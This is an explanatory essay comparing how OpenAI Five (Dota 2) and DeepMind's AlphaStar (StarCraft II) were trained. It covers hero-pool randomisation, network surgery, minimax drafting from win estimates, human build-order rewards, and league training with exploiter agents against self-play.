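The biggest jump came in the first two months, from one pair of line-ups to 11 million. In the same period OpenAI added wards, invisibility and Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither team. OpenAI said many people had expected these additions to take another year, and it credited its general-purpose training system for the speed.

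After that, progress was less steady. Drafts gave way to preset line-ups for the two games at The International, where a third party supplied the heroes. Preset line-ups are arguably a better test of breadth, because a program that drafts can favour heroes it plays well. Mirror matches returned in January 2019 for the first two games on a new version of Dota 2.

OpenAI Five's hero pool was always much smaller than the full game's. OpenAI (June 2018) acknowledged that restricting the heroes made the game "very different" from elite play, where teams draft from more than 100, but thought it differed less from ordinary public games.

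The courier column shows that a condition can matter a great deal even if it doesn't vary. In the early matches, each hero had its own indestructible courier, which kept bringing it healing items. As a result, OpenAI Five learned to attack constantly, where a human team would have had to retreat and recover. OpenAI switched to the normal single courier only six days before the end of the matches at The International. Until then, the program had practised every line-up under a rule that favoured one style of play.

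### Training on altered games

During training, OpenAI varied far more than the choice of heroes. This approach came from its earlier program for one-against-one Dota 2. In March 2017, that program could beat scripted bots but struggled against people. OpenAI then began to randomise the units' health, speed and starting level in training games, and the program started beating people. Later, one tester found a way to beat it consistently. OpenAI increased the randomisation, and the tester began to lose.

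OpenAI Five inherited these changes, and OpenAI added others. Berner and colleagues describe five kinds:

- **Starting strength.** Heroes began with slightly more or less gold, experience, armour, speed and other attributes than normal.
- **Line-ups.** Each team got a random set of heroes from the pool.
- **Items.** OpenAI randomly added, removed or swapped some of the scripted purchases. This prepared the program for opponents who bought other things, though teams with random items were probably weaker than real ones.
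- **Lanes.** Each hero got a random set of lanes and lost 0.15 of reward for every second it spent outside them, until a randomly chosen time in the game.
- **Roshan's health.** Roshan began with anything from almost no health to his full amount.

Randomizing Roshan's starting health addresses a problem in trial-and-error learning. Killing Roshan is valuable, but a beginner who attacks him at full health dies. By the time OpenAI Five's heroes were strong enough to win, it would already have learned to stay away. If Roshan sometimes starts the game nearly dead, even weak heroes can kill him by accident, and the network can learn that killing him is worthwhile. Its inputs included the change to his health, so it could learn when an attack was safe instead of learning that Roshan was always weak.

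OpenAI also used randomisation to keep the program from settling into one repetitive way of playing. It introduced lane assignments for this reason, after its heroes kept crowding into one lane, but a version trained without them did about as well. The evidence for the other changes comes mostly from the one-against-one program. That evidence is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled test on the five-player game.

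In real matches, all heroes start with their standard attributes and Roshan starts with full health. OpenAI Five therefore trained on a wider range of games than it would ever have to play, so the number of line-ups does not capture all the variety in its training.

### Would more heroes have made it much harder?

OpenAI tested this by training programs from scratch with pools of different sizes, up to 80 heroes. To compare them, it counted how many training updates each needed to reach a given level of skill. Training with 80 heroes ran at about 0.8 of the speed with 17. Berner and colleagues suggest that a program with the larger pool could therefore reach a similarly high level with about 20% more training. (By their own definition of speed, 0.8 works out at 25% more.)

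All the programs were tested in the same way, with only five heroes available, so both teams of five had to use the same line-up in every test game.

This makes the result more impressive in one way, because the 80-hero program had only about a fifth as much practice per game with each of the test heroes. With a pool of 80, any given hero is on a given team in about 6% of training games, compared with 29% for a pool of 17. The program had also almost certainly never played that exact line-up, which is one of 24 million that 80 heroes can make. It still needed only about a quarter more training, so much of what it learned from playing one hero must have been useful for the others.

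But the test did not measure how well the program played the other 75 heroes, which matters for playing the full game. It also covered only the earliest part of training, when a program is learning skills that every hero needs, such as collecting gold and knowing when to run away. The program learns the finer points of each hero later, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown could get worse then. The test also included only 80 heroes, while the full game had 117. Some Dota 2 heroes, such as Meepo, require a player to control several bodies at once, and OpenAI had removed items from the game to avoid that kind of control.

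OpenAI's attempt to add heroes to its main program went worse. After The International, it spent several weeks training OpenAI Five with pools of up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, OpenAI Five reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for professionals by April 2019. When OpenAI announced the win over OG, it did not yet know why progress was slow. It suggested that the network might be too small, that the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or that play with the new heroes might just need more time to catch up.

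These two results can both be right. In the experiment, the program learned all its heroes together, so while it was still playing a hero badly, its opponents were equally weak. In the main program, the new heroes had to learn against old ones that already played at a high level. OpenAI compares this to a person picking up a new hero when everyone else has mastered theirs. If that is the explanation, how much a larger pool slows training depends heavily on when the heroes are added. Still, the only attempt to reach professional level with more than 18 heroes used 25 and fell short, so the 20% estimate for a much larger pool should be treated as a guess.

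### Why a larger count need not mean a harder task

Swapping one hero leaves the other nine unchanged, so most of what the program has learned about the old line-up still applies to the new one. The 4.9 million possible line-ups are built from only 17 heroes, which form 136 pairs. If a line-up's strengths come mostly from its individual heroes and from how pairs of them work together or against each other, the program can learn much of what it needs without treating every line-up as a separate case. With 117 heroes, there would be billions of times more line-ups but only about 50 times as many pairs (6,786).

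Some heroes are harder to learn than others, however, and one difficult hero can take more learning than thousands of new combinations of familiar ones. OpenAI Five, for example, rated Earthshaker lower than human players do, apparently because it handled the geometry of his ability *Fissure* poorly.

OpenAI Five could also practise nearly all the line-ups it might face. Its 45,000 years of play amount to roughly 500 million games of 45 minutes each. Even if the same hero could appear on both teams, as in the hero-pool experiment, 17 heroes make only 38 million pairs of line-ups, which allows about 14 games for each pair. Some of that practice was on older versions of Dota 2 or with a slightly different pool, but few of the line-ups in its final matches can have been completely new to it. With all 117 heroes, this would be impossible, and in almost every game the program would have to rely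 on what it had learned from other line-ups.

A new race in StarCraft II is a much larger change than a new hero. OpenAI used one set of parameters for all 17 heroes, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each race. DeepMind may have done this for convenience, so one network might have been able to learn all three. Vinyals and colleagues report that after 44 days of training with the same method, the Protoss agent was rated 6,275 and the Zerg agent 5,835. By their formula, a player with that advantage wins about 78% of games. Each rating is based on few games, so the true gap could be quite different.

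A new map changes the distances, the narrow passages and the places to build, but not the units. AlphaStar Final's inputs include a grid showing the height of the ground and where units can walk or build, so it did not have to memorise each map.

There is some evidence that the 2018 AlphaStar could cope with unfamiliar maps. DeepMind discovered this by accident when someone left the map setting blank on its internal leaderboard, so the games ran on every map then in use on Battle.net. The agents still played decently, though not as well as on Catalyst LE. In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan takes this as a sign that AlphaStar had learned features of StarCraft that carry over from map to map. That seems reasonable, but DeepMind published no figures for the drop in strength, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

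Blizzard changed the set of official maps a few weeks before AlphaStar Final was tested on Battle.net. DeepMind chose not to retrain the program and had it play only on the four old maps that remained in the new set of seven. The rules allowed this, since human players may also exclude maps as long as they keep at least four. The test therefore did not show how the program would handle a map it had never seen.

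Starting conditions also leave out much of the variety in StarCraft II. Irpan observes that the draft decides a large part of a Dota 2 team's strategy, so both sides have some idea of what to expect. In StarCraft II, players can't see their opponent's plans at first, and those plans can range from attacking immediately to investing only in the economy. Two games with the same races, map and starting positions can therefore have very little in common after five minutes.

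### When the game itself changed

The companies that own the two games keep changing them, so the rules a program trains on can be out of date by the time it plays. Dota 2 got an update about every two weeks. OpenAI Five went through three major updates during its long training run, and OpenAI moved it to version 7.21d eight days before the match against OG.

OpenAI's answer was *surgery*, the method it used to carry old parameters into a changed network. The simplest case is a new input, such as the time until the next neutral creeps appear. If the first layer of the network multiplies its old inputs x by a matrix of parameters W, OpenAI adds columns of zeros for the new inputs n:

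$$\begin{bmatrix} W & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ n \end{bmatrix} = Wx$$

The result is unchanged, so the program plays exactly as well as before. Training can then change the zeros if the new information helps.

Enlarging the LSTM was harder. In August 2018 OpenAI doubled it to 4,096 units, which raised the total number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. If the new weights had started at zero, all the new units would have behaved identically throughout training. Large random weights would have disrupted the old memory, so OpenAI used small ones, as large as possible without noticeably weakening the program.

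Changes to the rules needed a different approach, since no choice of parameters can guarantee good play in a game that works differently. When a new version of Dota 2 came out, OpenAI often just switched the training games to it and let the program adapt. Where possible, OpenAI introduced a change in a few games at first and slowly raised the share to 100%. It learned to do this when it let the network control *buyback*, which brings a dead hero back at once for gold. The network initially used buyback worse than the script it replaced. When OpenAI made the switch in every game at once, the program adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill fell.

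OpenAI could not easily use surgery to remove anything from the network, so it left some obsolete inputs in place, fixed at constant values. When version 7.20 substantially changed Lich's abilities, OpenAI dropped him, reducing the pool from 18 heroes to 17. The program that had undergone all the surgeries also ended up weaker than Rerun. But Berner and colleagues estimate that starting again after each of the roughly twenty major changes, at two months each time, would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

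The 2018 AlphaStar trained on version 4.6.2 of StarCraft II. For AlphaStar Final, DeepMind began a new league from policies that had only imitated humans, without reusing any agents from earlier leagues. The human games came from versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6, and the program played on Battle.net in version 4.9.3, so it coped with some change in the rules between the games it imitated and its Battle.net games. Starting again was easier for DeepMind, whose league took 44 days, than it would have been for OpenAI in the middle of a ten-month run.

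## How did each system choose its strategy, and could it adapt?

Both programs could respond to an opponent's actions during a game, but neither could carry anything it learned from that opponent into the next game. In OpenAI Five's games, a separate search program picked the heroes and hand-written scripts picked their items, so much of the strategy came from outside the neural network. AlphaStar's network chose its own build order during the game, although human build orders had guided its training.

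### A drafting program built from a win predictor

OpenAI never trained its network to draft heroes. During training, the network received random heroes and learned to play as well as it could with them. In late June 2018, OpenAI added an output that estimated the team's probability of winning. OpenAI wanted to see how the program evaluated its position, but the output also made drafting possible.

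To train it, OpenAI needed to tell the network who went on to win from each moment of a game. But the training system processed games in segments of about 30 seconds, and only the last segment contains the result. Berner and colleagues filled the gap with the network's own predictions. For a segment ending at time t₂, the training target y is:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{last segment, the team wins} \\ 0 & \text{last segment, the team loses} \\ \hat{y}(t_2) & \text{any other segment} \end{cases}$$

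Here ŷ(t₂) is the network's estimate at the end of the segment. At first, only the estimates for the final half-minute are based on real results. As those improve, they become better targets for the segment before, and accuracy gradually spreads back to the start of the game.

In the first few frames, hardly anything differs between games except the heroes, so the network's estimate of its chance of winning is effectively a rating of the two line-ups. For its August 2018 match, OpenAI spent a week making up an opening frame for each of the 11 million possible pairs of line-ups, recording the network's estimates and writing a search that used them to draft heroes. By the OG match, the table of estimates had 4.9 million entries.

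The search is a *minimax*, which means that it picks the hero with the best worst case. Let A be the heroes the program's team has so far, B the opponent's heroes, and V(A, B) the value of the draft at that point. When both teams are complete, V is the estimate in the table. Before that:

$$V(A,B) = \begin{cases} \max_h V(A \cup \{h\}, B) & \text{if the program picks next} \\ \min_h V(A, B \cup \{h\}) & \text{if the opponent picks next} \end{cases}$$

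Suppose the program has one hero left to pick and the opponent picks last. With one hero, its chance of winning is 70% or 45%, depending on the opponent's reply. With another, it is 58% or 55%. The first hero is slightly better on average, but the search selects the second because a good opponent would answer the first with the reply that leaves the program a 45% chance.

The order in which a team picks its heroes does not affect the game. Each pair of full line-ups can be picked in 120 × 120 = 14,400 different orders, so the program saves a lot of computation by storing the value of each partial draft and reusing it.

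Before the first game against OG, the search estimated that OpenAI Five had a 52.8% chance of winning if both sides drafted perfectly. OG's first pick raised the estimate to 65.1%. Only the opponent's picks can change the estimate, because it is already based on the program making its own best picks. OpenAI Five then chose two heroes. OG's second and third picks raised the estimate further, but OG's last two left it unchanged because the search rated them as the best available.

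The network learned to predict winners from games against itself, so 65.1% was OpenAI Five's chance of winning if it were playing both sides. Berner and colleagues point out that people play the hero Riki, one of OG's last two picks, very differently from OpenAI Five. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG had built an unorthodox line-up to exploit what it saw as the program's weaknesses against early ambushes and unpredictable play, and had Topson play Riki in the middle lane. The search could not take such a plan into account. OG lost anyway, but one game can't show whether its picks were as poor as the network rated them.

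The August 2018 match gives three more predictions to check. After the first draft, OpenAI Five estimated that it had a 95% chance of winning. Human observers thought the draft was about even, but OpenAI Five won in 22 minutes. It won the second game in 25 minutes after estimating a 76.2% chance. In the third, the audience chose a line-up meant to put it at a disadvantage. Its estimate never rose above 17%, and it lost in 36 minutes. The two wins are weak evidence about the draft, because a program that was simply stronger than its opponents would have won with many line-ups. The loss is stronger evidence, because the program had beaten the same opponents earlier that day.

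OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) contrasts these one-sided games with the two at The International later that month, in which the program had preset line-ups and kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes before losing. The opponents were also much stronger and the courier rule had changed, so the line-ups may not be the reason for the difference.

### Drafting from a larger pool

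A complete table of line-ups is practical only for a small hero pool. Irpan, writing after the OG match, called the method a "quick hack" that would fail with all the heroes, and said a learned method would have to replace it. The table grows so quickly with the pool that a computer able to fill it in for 17 heroes in one second would need about 145 years for 117.

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent later trained a system to draft heroes in Honor of Kings, another game between teams of five. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a drafting program for a pool of 40 heroes, which can form over 200 billion pairs of opposing line-ups. The program combines neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a sample of the promising ways the draft could continue instead of all of them.

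*Which Heroes to Pick?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to matches of several games in which a team may use each hero only once. The best hero for the current game may be worth saving for a later one, so the program estimates each pick's value over the rest of the match, whereas OpenAI's search evaluated picks only for the game about to start.

### Items and abilities on a fixed schedule

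Scripts determined another part of OpenAI Five's strategy in advance. Each Dota 2 hero has four abilities, and the player chooses which to improve as the hero gains levels. OpenAI Five's heroes followed a fixed list for these improvements and bought their lasting items in a fixed order. The script also kept a certain set of *consumables* in stock, which are items used up for a single benefit such as healing, and stopped buying them after a certain time in the game.

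Human players often change their purchases to counter particular enemies, which OpenAI Five could not do. The network could still plan for its scripted purchases, because its inputs included the next item its hero would buy.

Most of the scripts dated from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. Berner and colleagues think the program could have become stronger without them, but giving the network control of another action took engineering work and could go wrong. A network that uses a new action badly at first may quickly learn never to use it, and never find the few situations where it helps. OpenAI saw no reason to take that risk once the program was already superhuman.

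### AlphaStar's build orders came from people

In StarCraft II, the closest thing to these choices is deciding what to build and in which order. DeepMind left that to the network but trained it with a summary of human strategy called the *statistic z*. Vinyals and colleagues computed a z for each recorded human game. It has two parts:

- **The build order:** the first 20 buildings and units that the player made.
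- **The cumulative statistics:** a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present at any point in the game.

During imitation learning, the network received z as an extra input, so it learned to predict what a player with that plan would do next. DeepMind set z to zero 10% of the time, so the network also learned to play without a plan.

In reinforcement learning, DeepMind drew a z at random from the human games and rewarded the agent for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the human made a pylon, a gateway, an assimilator and a cybernetics core (all Protoss buildings), and the agent left out only the assimilator, the distance is 1. For the cumulative statistics, the reward depended on the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries that differ. If the human's game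 included Observers but no Dark Templar, and the agent's included Dark Templar but no Observers, that adds 2 to the distance. Each of these rewards was active with a probability of 25%, so the agent was often rewarded only for winning. In some training games it received no z and could choose its own strategy.

These rewards kept the agent practising strategies that it might otherwise have dropped before learning to use them well. In a simplified experiment with Protoss against Protoss on one map, adding z raised the agent's rating from 1,400 to 1,540, enough to win roughly 60% of games against the version without it. DeepMind also used z to train specialist opponents that always tried the same plan, such as an early attack with cannons.

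DeepMind gave AlphaStar Final no z when it played on Battle.net. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a z describes a whole game that someone played against a different opponent. If the z includes nothing that can detect invisible units, an agent that follows it closely will be in trouble against an opponent who builds them. In training, the risk is justified because the agent learns a wider range of strategies, but in a match the z would only be a handicap.

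AlphaStar's opening was less fixed than OpenAI Five's item builds. The network sampled each action from a set of probabilities and could change its plan if it observed something unexpected.

### Changing plans in the middle of a game

A program can adapt during a game without changing its parameters. Its policy depends on everything it has observed, so seeing enemy aircraft can make it more likely to build anti-aircraft weapons. But it can only respond in ways it learned in training. If an opponent does something that rarely came up in training, the program cannot learn a new response.

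OpenAI Five learned to change its strategy depending on whether it was ahead or behind. Early in training, it went for large group fights instead of gathering resources. If it got ahead, it often won in under 20 minutes. If the enemy avoided the early fights, it fell behind and could not recover, and some of these losses took over 45 minutes. Later versions pressed their attack when they had a large lead, and avoided fights and gathered gold when they were behind. Berner and colleagues base this description on comments by human players and say that the program's style is hard to analyse rigorously.

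About five minutes into their first game, OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the program's estimate of its chance of winning fell. At around 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes, gathered its whole team in the middle lane and advanced, with its estimate at 95%. It also changed smaller plans. When OG's heroes chased Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden away from a tower the two were attacking, the network's predicted probability that they would help destroy it dropped to zero.

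The evidence on the 2018 AlphaStar is more mixed. In one game MaNa built Dark Templar, which are invisible. Irpan describes how AlphaStar began building Observers, which can reveal them, as soon as the Dark Templar came within range. AlphaStar clearly changed its plan in response to the opponent, though it could detect the units more easily than a person could. It received the positions of invisible units as data, whereas a human has to notice a faint shimmer on the screen. DeepMind also saw agents start a building and cancel it after the opponent had scouted it. That could be a bluff, but Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said it was hard to know why the agents did it.

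People who knew the games well disagreed about how flexible the agents were. Silver said many of them changed their mix of units significantly depending on what they saw. TLO watched all ten replays with MaNa and thought their choice of units still looked like a weakness. MaNa thought AlphaStar stuck too rigidly to basic units.

It's hard to tell whether AlphaStar kept to a strategy because it couldn't adapt or because the strategy was good. Immortals, a heavily armoured Protoss unit, normally beat Stalkers, a basic one. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar kept using Stalkers against Immortals and won, because it controlled the Stalkers more precisely than any human could. An agent that can win this way gains little from learning to switch, so continuing with Stalkers may have been right for AlphaStar even though it would be wrong for a person.

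The best-known failure to adapt came in AlphaStar's live game against MaNa in January 2019. MaNa repeatedly dropped units at AlphaStar's base from a Warp Prism, a flying transport, then picked them up and flew out of sight when AlphaStar's army came back to defend. Each time, AlphaStar moved its whole army back and forth across the map. A human player would probably have left a few defenders at home or built something to shoot down the transport. Meanwhile, MaNa built his own army, and he won with what *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) calls "careful scouting and an overpowering army of Immortals".

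AlphaStar's memory could in principle have recorded that this was the third or fourth drop, but the agent had not learned in training to treat a repeated drop differently from the first. It was a prototype with only seven days of training and a newly restricted view of the map. Silver said it was hard to know whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the opponents it had practised against. The pattern of MaNa's drops, however, suggests a gap in what the agent had learned more than a problem with seeing the drops.

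AlphaStar Final did scout its opponents. In a December 2019 broadcast, Vinyals and TLO reportedly showed it checking for particular enemy buildings, but described scouting as one of its weaker skills. In a game against Serral, the 2018 world champion, its Terran agent kept making units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack after Serral had switched to stronger units, and lost. These examples show that it could react to some things, but not how often it did. To measure that, a laboratory could replay the same position many times, change only what the program's scout sees, and count how often it then builds something different. Neither laboratory reports such an experiment.

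### What carried over to the next game

Neither program could work out why it had lost one game of a series and try something else in the next, as a professional can. AlphaStar's policy took in observations only from the current game, and DeepMind kept its parameters frozen during matches. OpenAI kept training OpenAI Five for nine days after the OG match, but only through self-play, so it could not learn from what OG had done. The drafting program responded to OG's picks in each game by looking them up in a table of self-play estimates, which could not reflect whether OG was unusually good or bad with a particular hero.

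After the match, the commentator Purge asked OG's N0tail whether his team could win a game against OpenAI Five if they played five more. N0tail was sure they would win at least one, and expected to win very reliably if they could play 50. Irpan reports that N0tail saw exploitable flaws in how the program handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see. OG never played the 50 games, but 29 teams beat OpenAI Five in the public event the following week, some more than once.

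DeepMind made it much harder for opponents to learn in this way in December 2018, because it sent a different agent to each game. DeepMind drew the agents from the league's *Nash distribution*, a set of weights that makes the agents as hard as possible to exploit as a group. If agent i beats agent j with probability Pᵢⱼ, the weights pᵢ satisfy, for every agent j in the league:

$$\sum_i p_i P_{ij} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

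No agent in the league can win more than half its games against the mixture, but any one member of the mixture may still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, if a draw counts as half a win, no strategy can average more than half a win per game against a mixture that plays each move a third of the time. But a member of that mixture that always plays rock loses every game to an opponent that always plays paper.

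AlphaStar's agents played differently from one another. According to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one massed Disruptors, which fire slow, powerful explosives, while others preferred Stalkers with *Blink*, a short-range jump. Some of these preferences came from the rewards. One agent received a reward of 2 instead of 1 for a win if it had built at least one Disruptor.

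DeepMind also drew the agents without replacement, so no agent played twice in the same match. A weakness MaNa found in one agent could help him in the next game only if the next agent shared it. The 5–0 scores therefore show that ten agents could each beat a professional who was facing them for the first time, but not how long any of them would have kept winning.

MaNa still learned from the series because the agents that beat him shared some habits, such as making workers well past the point where most players would stop. He tried this against another agent in the live game in January and thought it worked well. AlphaStar did not learn between games in this way.

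In his post on the training methods, Irpan writes that he and several friends wanted to see a professional play a long series against a single agent, to find out whether the professional could learn to exploit the agent and whether it would adapt to the professional. He predicted that DeepMind would keep changing agents, since sticking to one was harder. DeepMind did later stop rotating agents, and AlphaStar Final had a single neural network for each race (DeepMind, 2019). But it played under anonymous accounts against opponents chosen by Battle.net, so few people could have knowingly practised against it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

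### Does the draft settle the strategy?

Irpan thinks Dota 2 teams largely settle their strategy in the draft, because certain combinations of heroes work best with certain styles of play. StarCraft II players, he says, start with their strategies hidden. If he is right, adapting during the game should matter more in StarCraft II.

OpenAI Five's games support part of this. The audience's draft in August 2018 left the program with almost no chance of winning, and after the draft its item and ability choices also followed a script. The script was a limit of OpenAI Five rather than of Dota 2, since human players make those choices during the game and can surprise each other with them.

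The win estimates also rate how strong a line-up is, not how a team will use it, which is what Irpan is describing. The same hero can be played in very different ways, as people and OpenAI Five did with Riki. OpenAI Five also changed its own style during training, from constant fighting to an approach that depended on whether it was ahead, while drawing on much the same heroes. The draft evidently narrows a team's options, but the team still has to decide when to fight, which lanes to give up and where to send each hero.

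The argument is stronger for StarCraft. When both players choose Protoss, that choice reveals almost nothing about their plans, and a wrong guess in the first few minutes can lose the game. Yet the 2018 AlphaStar didn't have to become good at adapting. Many of its agents had a preferred style and executed it so well that their opponents had to do most of the adapting. Hidden strategies make scouting valuable, but a program with good enough unit control can apparently beat professionals without being especially good at scouting.

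Irpan also argued that if StarCraft has several viable strategies that beat one another, a single agent that tries to represent them all may never stabilize, and a group of agents with different strategies should be easier to maintain. AlphaStar Final shows that one network per race can hold enough strategies to reach Grandmaster level. But DeepMind needed a league of opponents to train those networks, so Irpan may have been right about training, even though the finished program could play without the league.

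## Why did DeepMind train a league when OpenAI relied mostly on self-play?

DeepMind expected self-play agents in StarCraft II to cycle through strategies, and its experiments showed that an agent trained this way forgets how to beat some of its own earlier versions. OpenAI worried about the same problem in Dota 2 but used a simpler remedy, playing one training game in five against an old version of the program. Neither lab reports trying the other's method on its own game, so the choice of method is weak evidence of which game has the richer strategy.

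### How self-play can go in circles

In some games, if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game *transitive* if every agent v has a rating f(v) and the result φ depends only on the difference:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

A positive φ means v beats w. Self-play suits games in which a version that beats the latest one must also beat all the earlier ones.

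Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. A program that always plays rock and trains against itself will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. StarCraft II can have similar cycles. An early attack beats a player who puts everything into workers, solid defences beat the early attack, and the player with all the workers eventually overwhelms the one who built defences. Strategies that beat each other in a cycle are *non-transitive*.

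Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. For training, the important quantity is the size of the cyclic part among the strategies a program actually tries.

Self-play can also make a program forget how to counter old strategies. If its recent versions have all stopped attacking early, defending against early attacks no longer helps it win training games. Later updates can then overwrite that skill, and early attacks start to work again.

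The classic remedy is *fictitious play*, which trains each new version against a mixture of all the earlier ones. If the earlier versions played rock and then paper, self-play chooses scissors next because it only has to beat paper. Fictitious play has to do well against an even mixture of rock and paper, so it chooses paper again, which beats rock and ties with paper. Over many rounds, the share of each move approaches a third, and no opponent can exploit that mixture. This guarantee applies to the average of all the versions, not to the latest one.

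### OpenAI's pool of past versions

Berner and colleagues call the loss of old skills in self-play *strategy collapse*. They describe their method as similar in spirit to fictitious play, except that they used the latest version of the program instead of an average.

Every ten iterations, OpenAI saved a copy of the program and gave it a score q. In the 20% of games against old versions, it chose version i with a probability proportional to e to the power of its score:

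$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A version with a score 1 point higher is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Each new copy started with the highest score in the pool. If the old version won the game, its score stayed the same. If the current program won, the old version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

N is the number of saved versions and η is a learning rate, fixed at 0.01. Over time, the program played fewer games against opponents it could easily beat.

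Dividing by pᵢ corrects for how often each version plays. A version that plays half as often loses twice as many points per defeat, so in the long run its score falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current program beats it. If the pool holds 100 saved versions, and the program beats one of them 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, those two versions' scores move about 1 point further apart over 25,000 games against the pool.

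Because the scores never rose, an old version that the program had forgotten how to beat returned only gradually, as the scores of the others fell. The scores also gave OpenAI a rough measure of progress. Old versions soon dropped out of use while the program was improving quickly, but it met a much wider range of them once progress slowed.

In OpenAI's paper, Berner and colleagues describe no test of the 80/20 split and acknowledge that they set many details, including some large ones, without full experiments. Besides using old versions, OpenAI added variety by randomising its training games.

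### Main agents and exploiters

Training against a pool of past versions won't expose a weakness that every version shares and none can exploit. DeepMind's league includes agents trained to find such weaknesses.

For each of StarCraft II's three races, DeepMind trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Only the main agents were meant to play against people. All twelve agents had the same computing resources, so three-quarters of the training hardware went to the exploiters. The table gives the rules that Vinyals and colleagues describe. A reset returns an agent to the policy trained only to imitate humans.

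| Type of agent | Opponents during training | When a copy joins the league | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with some games against their older copies while it is losing badly | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
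| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after every copy |

A main exploiter does not have to be good at StarCraft overall. If the main agent cannot stop an early attack with cannons, the exploiter can win with that attack, even though a sound opponent would easily beat it. A copy of the exploiter then joins the league, and the main agent keeps playing against that copy until it learns how to respond. The original exploiter starts again from human-like play, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness. League exploiters search for strategies that beat everyone in the league, including the other exploiters.

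This works only if an exploiter can become a strong opponent soon after a reset. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft II system, reports that exploiters with less training could hardly catch up with the main agent.

The league behind the 2018 AlphaStar was less structured. According to Irpan, each agent had a slightly different reward, and some were rewarded for exploiting specific other agents.

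### Choosing the hardest opponents

Fictitious play wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time. DeepMind's version, *prioritised fictitious self-play*, gives each opponent a weight based on x, the agent's current win rate against it:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p$$

The chance of meeting an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The table compares the resulting shares of games with those from two other rules.

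| Win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

DeepMind used the rule in the last column for main exploiters and struggling main agents. An agent that loses nearly every game gets little information about which actions help, so it learns more from opponents near its own level.

The weighting matters most when a single exploiter has found a weakness. Suppose an agent beats 99 of the league's 100 other players 90% of the time and the last one only 10% of the time. If it played them all equally often, it would meet the difficult opponent in 1% of its games, and learning to beat it every time would raise its average win rate by less than one percentage point. With p = 2, that opponent appears in 45% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues argue that an agent trained to maximise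 its average win rate can ignore rare but strong counter-strategies without lowering that average much, which leaves it easy to exploit.

### What DeepMind's experiments showed

DeepMind tested parts of its method in a simplified setting, with Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Training lasted 10 billion steps, which would take a few days at the speed of the full league, while AlphaStar Final trained for 44 days. The basic version used only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. It appears in all three parts of the table with a rating of 1,540, on a scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0.

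| What DeepMind varied | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the league | Main agents only | 1,540 |
| | With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| | With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 |
| Choice of opponents | Self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,540 |
| | Self-play only | 1,519 |
| | Prioritised fictitious self-play only | 1,273 |
| | Fictitious self-play only | 1,143 |
| Use of human games | None | 149 |
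| | Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| | Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| | With a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| | With rewards for following human build orders and unit choices | 1,540 |

Exploiters made the main agents considerably stronger. A lead of 284 points means winning roughly 70% of games. But 20 of the 57 test opponents used for the ratings were league exploiters from DeepMind's full league, and main agents that had trained with league exploiters may have had an advantage against such opponents. Exploiters also have to be trained, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three agent types greatly increase the computation required. DeepMind did not report how strong the main agents would have become if that extra computation had gone into training them instead.

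Self-play alone was rated only 21 points below the mixture, but it did much worse on DeepMind's measure of forgetting. This measure took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training. The result was 46% for self-play and between 69% and 71% for the other three methods. So at a typical point in training, the self-play agent lost to at least one of its past versions more often than it won. Agents that trained only against past players forgot less but were much weaker overall.

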